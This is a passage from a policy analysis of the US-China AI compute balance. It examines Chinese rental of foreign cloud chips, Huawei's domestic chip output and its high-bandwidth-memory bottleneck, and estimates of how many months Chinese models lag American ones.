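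The limit of 12 million TPP equals only 200 of Nvidia's B300s, and Morrison Foerster notes that networked data centres count as one if they share their work. To use 100,000 H100e without a licence, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 130 separate data centres. That would be impractical for a single large training run, but it could work for inference, because each copy of a model runs on its own.

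### How much China rents

The known deals are large. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. In December 2025 China's Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, roughly 34,000 H100e. In a smaller deal, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

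Nobody publishes a total for the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, so King tried to put bounds on it in May 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how the companies rent these chips.

For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon supplied from 2022 to 2025. King removed sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left 16 million, and then subtracted the chips that cloud companies had set aside for American frontier labs, which left 11 million. King's final figure for chips available to rent was about 9 million. That figure covers the whole market, which China shares with every other customer, and King considers it far larger than anything reporters have found.

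The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from reports of actual rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. If some deals went unreported, the true figure would be higher, though companies had less reason to hide lawful rentals than smugglers have to hide shipments. A ChinaTalk simulation produced an estimate of about 1 million.

A newer estimate allows a rough check. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative founded by Konstantin Pilz, found that data centres in the United States supply about 13 per cent of China's remote access. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the center attributes most of that share to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwells from American clouds by the end of 2026. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 150,000 H100e. If ByteDance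 accounted for the entire American share, China's total remote access would be about 1.2 million H100e. If it accounted for only half, the total would be about 2.3 million. These figures are rough because the center's estimate for ByteDance ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 chips.

King estimates that renting adds more than 60 per cent to China's compute, using the lower bound for rented compute. ChinaTalk's estimate of a million rented H100e would add at least 80 per cent. Both percentages imply that China had only about 1.1 to 1.25 million H100e before renting, which leaves out smuggled chips. With smuggled chips included, China had about 1.9 million, and renting adds between 35 and 55 per cent.

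In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". Older figures give a similar share of 53 per cent, based on 1.2 million H100e of lawful and home-made chips, a median estimate of 660,000 for smuggling and King's estimate of 670,000 for renting, though both of these routes are disputed. If Grunewald is right, an analyst who counted only the chips that China bought lawfully or made itself would overstate the American lead almost twofold.

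ChinaTalk's figures agree too. Its estimates for lawful purchases, domestic production and smuggling add up to 1.8 million H100e. Adding a million rented chips gives 2.8 million, which matches its estimate of China's total compute. That total therefore seems to cover all the chips Chinese companies can use, including those abroad.

ChinaTalk suggests estimating how much computing power China rents by subtracting the capacity of its own chips from Chinese companies' demand. The method is too imprecise for now. If China's chips deliver 40 per cent of their maximum output, rather than the 20 per cent that ChinaTalk assumes, they would meet all of that demand without any renting.

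### What renting does to the ratio

Suppose the United States has 100 chips, China has 10 and other countries have 20. China then gets the use of five more.

| How China gets five more chips | Chips the US can use | Chips China can use | Ratio by use | Ratio by ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gets none | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It smuggles them from another country | 100 | 15 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| It rents them from a company in another country | 100 | 15 | 6.7 | 10 |
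| It rents them from an American company | 95 | 15 | 6.3 | 10 |

Renting from an American company changes the ratio most, because Americans lose the use of every chip that China gains (k is 1 in the break-even formula). The advantage over chips from other countries is small at first but grows as the two sides approach parity. To reach parity, China would need only 45 more chips if it rented them from American companies, but 90 if they came from other countries, which is more than those countries have. This assumes that the cloud provider has a fixed number of chips. If it uses the rent to buy more, k falls towards zero.

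The next table applies this to the end-of-2025 figures of 16.5 million H100e for the United States and 1.9 million for China, including the median estimate of smuggled chips.

| H100e that China rents | Ratio if they come from other countries | Ratio if they come from the US total | Lag if effective compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 8.9 | 11 months |
| 670,000 (King) | 6.5 | 6.3 | 10 months |
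| 1 million (ChinaTalk) | 5.8 | 5.4 | 9 months |

Most actual rentals probably fall between the two columns. The data centres are outside the United States, but American cloud companies own some of them. Tan reports that the largest of these companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

Renting threatens a fivefold American lead more than smuggling alone does. If smuggling is at its median estimate, the lead falls below fivefold once China rents 1.2 to 1.4 million H100e. That is not far above ChinaTalk's estimate and within the range that the ByteDance figure implies for the end of 2026, though the American stock of chips has also grown since 2025. If smuggling is at its upper bound of 1.6 million, renting about 400,000 to 500,000 H100e is enough, and China already rents more than that.

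China would need to rent about 7.3 million H100e from American stock to reach parity. Smugglers could not plausibly deliver that many, but the rental market has 9 million. China rents far less than that now, and it would have to outbid most of the market's other customers to reach parity. Still, the supply is large enough that the American lead depends on the law and on who gets the rental contracts.

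Renting also gives Chinese labs better chips than they can buy. When King wrote, H200 licences were reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer and Nvidia could not sell Blackwells to China at all, but Chinese companies could rent as many of either as they could find. ByteDance's 60,000 rented Blackwells have more computing power than the 100,000 H100 equivalents used in the largest American training runs of 2025, but they come from more than one provider, so ByteDance may not be able to use them all for a single run.

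### Whether renting is as good as owning

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, Rogelberg reports. This is nearly true for training a model. OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models on rented chips, and a Chinese lab that rents the same hardware can do the same. The lab can then copy the trained model home, since a model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

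When a rival rents chips abroad, their owner keeps control and can end the service, whereas nobody can recall a chip that has reached Shenzhen. Tan describes this as an argument for allowing rentals until China's AI becomes more threatening, because Washington can cut off access only once. Doing so early would give up that leverage for a small gain and encourage China to replace American chips faster. The argument depends on Washington recognising the right moment. If it waits until a Chinese lab has trained a dangerous model, the lab will still have the model after it loses the chips.

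The use of rented chips is also easier to monitor. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, but they technically could, and US intelligence law lets the government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries for this reason. The 13 per cent share for data centres on American soil fits that explanation. It also weakens the case for renting as a source of intelligence, since most of the activity takes place where American agencies can see less. The November rule could unintentionally drive Chinese customers from Malaysia to Virginia, where American agencies would see more of their work, but American companies would then have fewer chips for everyone else.

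Renting chips to Chinese customers also brings in revenue, and many of those in South-East Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years. Nvidia argues that broad access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Supporters of controls reply that it helps Chinese developers catch up and take customers from American AI companies, so cloud providers and chipmakers would profit at the expense of companies such as OpenAI. Revenue is a reason to rent chips out rather than refuse access, but not a reason to prefer renting to selling, since Nvidia also earns money from sales.

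### If the renting stops in a crisis

Suppose China has 1.9 million H100e of its own and rents another million from American companies, and then Washington ends all the contracts at once because of a crisis over Taiwan. China loses 35 per cent of the compute it was using but keeps every model its labs have finished training. The United States gets a million H100e back, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute rises from 5.4 to 8.9.

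The American lead, measured in time, barely changes on the day of the cut-off. It then grows by two to three months, mostly because China needs just over two months to make up for the lost chips at its normal growth rate of tenfold a year. A government that expected the cut-off could limit this increase by finishing its most important training runs beforehand.

Cutting off the rented chips would immediately change how many AI systems each side can run. If China used those chips for inference, it would lose about a third of its AI systems, possibly when it most wanted them. The effect would be smaller if the chips did other work. Some of the chips ByteDance rents in America may serve TikTok's US business, which ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of, and cutting those off would affect American users more than the Chinese government.

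If what matters is crossing a capability threshold, the effect of cutting off rented chips depends on timing. If a Chinese lab is halfway through training a model that can break into well-defended networks, and has too few chips at home to finish, the cut-off could delay that capability. A cut-off a week after training ends would achieve almost nothing, because the lab needs far fewer chips to use the model than to train it.

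Renting chips abroad would have a lasting effect on a lead that compounds, because research needs chips every day. In the equation Tadepalli uses, a 35 per cent loss of research compute would slow China's software progress by 18 per cent if people still do most of the research, and by 35 per cent if AI does all of it.

These results assume that the US government can stop the renting. It can do so most easily in the United States, where China rents least. Elsewhere the chips belong to companies under other governments. Under the November rule, data centres that still serve Chinese customers without a licence after 17 February 2027 face "future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that wants Nvidia's next chips. But in a crisis, an owner with close ties to China and many working servers might give up the new chips and keep serving Chinese customers.

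## Can domestically made chips replace imported ones?

Washington can refuse a licence or end a rental contract, but it cannot directly control the chips China makes for itself. It can only restrict the foreign machines and memory used to make them. Chinese factories are therefore the one source of chips that could keep growing after all the others had closed, and any claim about America's lead in compute has to account for how much they can produce.

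### The scarcest part sets the output

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, increasingly relies on SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, for processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's arithmetic. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older machines and exposes each layer of a chip several times. Epoch AI, in a 2026 study of Huawei's published plans, estimates that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

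A designer can make up for large transistors with a larger die, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of good dies (the yield) is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, a die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12 per cent. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main chip of 2025, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 uses two of about 400. By the same formula, the smaller size raises the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. That is probably why Huawei shrank the dies, even though the 950 is slower than the 910C at 16-bit arithmetic.

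The die needs HBM beside it, and a packaging plant has to join the two on a base of very fine wiring. If a chip takes d dies and m memory stacks, a company with D good dies, M stacks and room to package P chips can finish

min(D / d, M / m, P)

chips. Extra dies add nothing while memory is short. A network then has to link thousands of finished chips, and software has to divide the work among them. Neither affects how many chips a factory turns out, but both affect how much work the chips do.

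### Memory is the shortage

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues made this calculation in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They found that Huawei had plenty of dies, since TSMC had made more than 2.9 million for it in breach of the export controls and SMIC was expanding. They estimated that, with enough memory, Huawei could finish more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. But they expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

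Huawei had been relying on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. Patel and colleagues predicted that once this stock ran out, Huawei could not make even a million chips a year without more foreign memory.

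Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, because half of them do not use HBM. The last column below shows each chip count multiplied by the chip's speed relative to an H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile, plus memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 |
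| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The rows add up to about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. More than 40 per cent of that computing power depends on foreign memory, most of which comes from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this year.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM matter most for the future, but they may not exist. Epoch AI's figure is close to SemiAnalysis's 250,000 to 300,000, but the two are not independent, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's factories from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished chip, so CXMT would have had to be making HBM in quantity by the summer. According to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026), no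 Chinese company was doing so as late as 25 November. Huawei ships HBM under its own brand but has not named the manufacturer. Without these chips, Huawei's output for 2026 would fall to about 760,000 H100e.

CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of current Samsung and SK Hynix products, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), but the design will not help much until someone can manufacture it.

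The memory shortage has raised the price of Huawei's chips. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that the 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) in September, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 would buy 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on the 950DT, and the same memory bandwidth. At the price Reuters reported, it would buy about 6 times as much arithmetic and nearly twice the bandwidth.

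Smugglers now deal in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as chips. Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Information, describes how they exploit a gap in the rules. The rules ban sales of HBM on its own, but whether they ban a packaged chip depends on its processor. Packaging firms therefore attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak for any data centre, and couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China. Workshops there melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away, though many of the memory stacks crack. Huawei has reportedly told customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Korean memory, and has asked some of them to find it themselves. The investigation relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, but Huawei's reported request suggests that it doesn't have enough Chinese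 HBM.

### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so their total computing power will be 23 million H100 equivalents, about 26 times Huawei's 880,000. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei makes no more than 6 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

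Counting only the chips with Chinese HBM, the gap is about 200 times. Epoch AI splits it into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory

| Year | Gap in usable memory | Gap in computing power per gigabyte | Gap in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 | 2.7 | About 200 |
| 2028 | 11 | 9 | About 100 |

CXMT's expansion shrinks the first factor, but the second grows because Nvidia moves to much faster chips while SMIC's process improves only slightly. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, but SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20 per cent, so most of the gain has to come from bigger dies or more dies per package. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be the first to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024.

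The figure of 200 overstates China's dependence on foreign parts because it leaves out the 750,000 chips with slower memory, which China can probably also make on its own. Including them gives about 500,000 H100e and a gap of 46. For 2028, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei returns to using HBM in all its chips, as Huawei's published plans suggest.

In one of its stress tests, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it. Huawei's output then rises from about 1 million H100e to 11 million, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Without smuggling, Nvidia would have 11 times as much memory as Huawei that year, so the smuggled memory would give Huawei roughly as much as Nvidia. Huawei's output would still be only about a ninth of Nvidia's because it gets a ninth as much computing power from each gigabyte.

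Epoch AI calls that amount of smuggling implausible because it would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. Smugglers charge far more than that. A Shenzhen broker quoted about $4,000 for one unit of HBM3E, which had cost several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a stack of 24 to 36 gigabytes, the same quantity would cost $300 billion to $450 billion at that price.

Another test assumes that China's memory industry grows much faster than analysts expect. By the end of 2030, it processes 2 million wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. But Nvidia's output will presumably keep growing after 2028. If it continued to slightly more than double each year, as Epoch AI expects for 2026 to 2028, Huawei's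 output in 2030 would be only 3 or 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Counting only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts the bandwidth gap at 71 times in 2026 and 32 times in 2028, compared with 200 and 100 times for arithmetic. Counting all of Huawei's memory sources lowers the 2026 bandwidth gap to roughly 18 times. China's position is therefore still weak, but better for running models than for training them.

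McGuire's forecast uses deliberately generous assumptions, under which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's output is still only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 (5 in the main text) and 2 per cent in 2027. The 4 and 2 per cent shares match Anthropic's figures. Under McGuire's more moderate assumptions, which halve the number of chips, the share falls to 1 per cent by 2027.

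The first of these assumptions was less generous than McGuire thought. McGuire describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier, and Epoch AI now estimates 800,000. The later assumptions still look generous. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, well below McGuire's 2 million, and most of the stockpile will not be available for Huawei's 2027 production.

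### From two companies to two countries

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia does not fully capture the gap between China and the United States, because other companies in both countries design AI chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Cambricon, a Chinese company, shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025 and that Iluvatar CoreX, another, had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. In the United States, Google and Amazon design their own chips. American companies also sell part of their output to buyers abroad.

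Shares from the studies above allow a rough conversion of the company figures into national ones. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of the computing power that Chinese designers produce, which puts the Chinese total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100e. If Nvidia accounts for 63 per cent of American production, as the Institute for Progress estimated, the American total is about 36 million. If American buyers take three quarters of that, the United States gains 27 million H100e, about 25 times the Chinese total. This is almost the same as the ratio of 26 for the two companies, because the adjustments raise both figures by similar proportions.

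Chinese factories would have to produce two and a half times their estimated 2026 output to bring this ratio below 10, five times to bring it below 5, and 25 times to reach parity. Domestic production alone is therefore too small to overturn any of these claims in 2026. But it reduces the number of chips China could get by the other routes before the American lead in new chips fell below ten to one. That threshold is 2.7 million H100e from all sources, and Chinese factories already supply 1.1 million.

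The smaller Chinese chip designers add less than their number suggests. They compete with Huawei for the same memory, and Epoch AI expects their share of CXMT's HBM to rise from 25 per cent in 2026 to 35 per cent in 2028. Their chips also use different software and networks, so a lab cannot easily combine them with Huawei's in one large training run. But they can run smaller jobs, such as experiments and responding to users' queries, which frees the big Ascend clusters for training.

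### Reasons substitution might go faster

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix does the same with 384, at less than half the speed per chip, and its coming SuperPoD connects 8,192. At that size Huawei has to build the network in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system. Data for a distant chip has to cross links that thousands of other chips share.

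This arrangement suits mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each fragment of text. A large system can spread the sub-networks over many chips, so each chip needs to hold and run less. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but Huawei has not published measurements of how well the SuperPoD works. Its chip supply is also limited, since the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

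Huawei's 950PR, a chip designed for a single stage of inference, supplies over 40 per cent of the company's computing power in 2026. When a user sends a request, the system first reads all of it (prefill) and then writes the answer one fragment at a time (decode). Prefill, like training, needs a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little memory bandwidth, so Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, using memory that CXMT could already make in bulk, and saved its HBM for the 950DT.

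SemiAnalysis had considered this kind of memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for large-scale inference with leading models, which is largely why its forecast of fewer than a million chips now looks too low. Forecasts that rest on one bottleneck can go wrong this way because engineers work hardest on the part that holds them up. However, a data centre full of prefill chips still needs chips with HBM to generate the answers.

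McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in generating electricity, and cheap power makes inefficient chips less expensive to run. This advantage may matter less for the newest chips. Cunningham estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per fragment of text as Nvidia's GB300, while the older 910C uses three times as much. Power also isn't the limit on China today. By Cunningham's figures, 16,000 Ascend chips in CloudMatrix systems draw about 23 megawatts, so a whole year of Huawei's production would need around 2 gigawatts. Cheap power will help more once memory is plentiful and China can use large numbers of chips to make up for their weakness.

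Software could improve faster than hardware. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is good in large part because leading labs push it to its limits and report what breaks. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could do the same for CANN, Huawei's equivalent, because the chip shortage gives them a reason to get the most out of each chip. DeepSeek already shows signs of doing this. It gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to its V4 model, according to Tom's Hardware. In December 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its models on Ascend chips, as Chu reported in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) for the state-run Global Times.

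Better software can only use more of the capacity that the chips already have. Huawei reported using about 30 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed in one large training run. Even at 100 per cent, which nobody reaches, the same chips would do only 3.3 times as much work, while the gap with Nvidia in 2026 is 26-fold.

### What domestic chips have trained

Training demands more of domestic chips than inference does, because thousands of chips have to exchange results continuously for weeks and one failure can stall them all. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, for example, could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

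Announcements since then have often blurred the distinction between stages of training. Pre-training, the first stage, takes the most computation and communication between chips. The later stages, known as post-training, consist largely of generating answers and scoring them, so they resemble inference. In June 2026, Shen knew of no top Chinese model that had been pre-trained on domestic chips (*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, 2026).

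Huawei said that its chips supported DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, and Reuters reported that they had done some of the training, but neither specified which stage. In a leaked talk with investors, DeepSeek's founder said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but finds no evidence that they did the pre-training. A separate Huawei-led team says it post-trained DeepSeek's largest model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026).

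Reports conflict on which chips the Chinese lab Z.ai used to train its GLM-5 model. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* repeats a report that Z.ai used only Huawei chips. But according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, Z.ai's own paper describes adapting the model to several domestic chips, a weaker claim that could be true even if Z.ai trained it on Nvidia chips. The report of Huawei-only training is also hard to reconcile with Shen's finding about four months later. Training on Huawei chips is better documented for GLM-Image, an image model that Z.ai says it trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip*.

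The most impressive domestic run is LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. It has 1.6 trillion weights, and Meituan says that it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Only about 48 billion of the weights are active at a time. Using the standard approximation of six operations per active weight for each fragment of training text, Cunningham estimates the total as

6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 operations

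Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's H800. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests the older 910B or something similar. At plausible efficiency, the training run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan says the run finished without going back to an earlier saved version of the model. Cunningham finds the account technically feasible, although Meituan has not published the run's duration or failure rate. The model is well below the frontier, performing at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

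China Telecom has also trained several models from start to finish on Ascend chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), which it wrote with Huawei, covers models the largest of which has more than a trillion weights. In November 2026 the company released another model, which it had pre-trained on 8,192 of Huawei's 910C chips, according to Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026). So Chinese companies can now pre-train very large models without Nvidia, but it is still unclear how efficiently they can do it.

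Cunningham estimates that in practice one GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Ascend chips, though its rated arithmetic speed is only about five times that of one Ascend. In inference, it does the work of about three. If these ratios held for all the chips the two companies make, Nvidia's 26-fold lead over Huawei in 2026 would become 42- to 52-fold in training and 15- to 17-fold in inference.

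A training run the size of the one for Kimi K3, Moonshot's largest model, would take about 49 days on 50,000 950DTs and about five days on the same number of GB300s. The final run may account for a fifth or less of a project's computation, so Cunningham thinks a lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 generation for much of a year. That is 16 to 31 per cent of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. A national champion could probably get that many, but several competing labs could not all do so.

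The next real test may be DeepSeek's V5 model, which the company plans to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Supply remains tight. Chi and Xu's *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the founder of the Chinese lab MiniMax named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on its new M4 model.

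### The answer depends on the date

China cannot replace imported chips with domestic ones through 2028. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei can with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2028 is a ratio of 100, which corresponds to a lag of 24 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. That lag is at the top of Anthropic's forecast, but China would be that far behind only if it had had no other chips for years. If AI becomes decisive by 2028, the chips China imports, smuggles and rents will matter far more than the ones it makes.

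The 2030s are much less certain, because several limits could ease at about the same time. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, but makes no such prediction for later years. Huawei also plans to use a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on top of another, in its Ascend chips from 2030. It aims to match the transistor density of a process several generations ahead of SMIC's by 2031.

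Stacking is difficult because both layers have to work. If 70 per cent of dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will. For 800-square-millimetre dies with a 12 per cent yield, only about 1 per cent of stacks will. Huawei is therefore starting with small phone chips. Nvidia expects to stack circuits from a much finer process in 2028, two years before Huawei's first stacked Ascend.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output grows from about 1 million H100e in 2028 to between 12 and 18 million in 2030, or 3.5- to 4.2-fold a year. The table gives rough dates if this growth continues, starting from a ratio of 100 in 2028.

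| Growth of Nvidia's output per year | Ratio falls to 10 | Ratio falls to 5 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold, as Epoch AI expects for 2026–2028 | 2031–2033 | 2032–2034 | 2034–2037 |
| 1.5-fold | 2030–2031 | 2031–2032 | 2032–2034 |

These dates are earlier than is likely, because no industry can keep growing that fast for long and the starting scenario is already optimistic. They still show that the outcome depends as much on Nvidia as on Huawei. If a shortage of power or money slowed American production, China could close much of the gap without any breakthrough.

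China could reach a given threshold of computing power sooner than the ratio suggests. In the optimistic scenario, Huawei makes about as much computing power in 2030 as the whole United States had at the end of 2025. Whether that is enough to train a frontier model depends on how fast training runs grow. The largest run of 2025 used 100,000 H100e. If runs grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with the supply of chips, the largest run of 2030 will use about 10 million H100e, which China could match with one year of Huawei's output. If they grow fivefold a year, the largest will use more than 300 million, far more than China could supply.

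Analysts can be fairly sure that Chinese factories will be a minor source of chips in 2028. How much those factories will matter in 2035 depends on CXMT's yields, China's progress in lithography and the growth of American production, and none of these studies tries to predict those that far ahead.

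## If the rival has so much less compute, why are its models only months behind?

At the end of 2025, American companies had about nine times as much computing power as Chinese companies, or about six times as much if the chips Chinese companies rent are counted as theirs. Chip shipments show a similar gap. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Yet most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models only three to eight months behind the best American ones.

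### How analysts measure the gap

The usual way to measure the gap is to take a Chinese model's score and find when an American model first scored as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The best open-weight model now comes from China. Epoch AI uses its own index of overall capability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of that index for cybersecurity.

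Two governments run tests as well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026), the US government's testing centre, examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro and later, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model from Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | What it compares with the American frontier | Lag |
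|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight models since January 2026, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
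| Epoch AI | The best Chinese models since 2023, overall | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different dates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September 2026. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), a lag of 52 days. It published the weights on 4 November, which gives a lag of 64 days. Measured to the present, the lag was 93 days on 3 December and will keep rising until a Chinese lab releases something better. An average over several years, like Epoch AI's seven months, avoids this problem but hides any recent change.

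The choice of tests matters more. CAISI treats models like pupils sitting an exam. It assumes that model i solves task j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − δj))

where θi is the model's ability and δj the task's difficulty, and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as able as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models that were only two months old.

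The two sets of results differ because they cover different tasks. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, so those tests can no longer show a gap. On PortBench, a test that CAISI built and keeps private, models have to rewrite a program in another programming language, and V4 Pro scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI is part of one of the two competing governments, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, similarly puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

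Exaggeration by Chinese labs probably doesn't explain the small gap. SPAR (2026) compared 194 self-reported scores with independent ones and found that labs overstate their results by about five percentage points, with no significant difference between the two countries. It also found that the measured gap varies almost fivefold depending on the metric.

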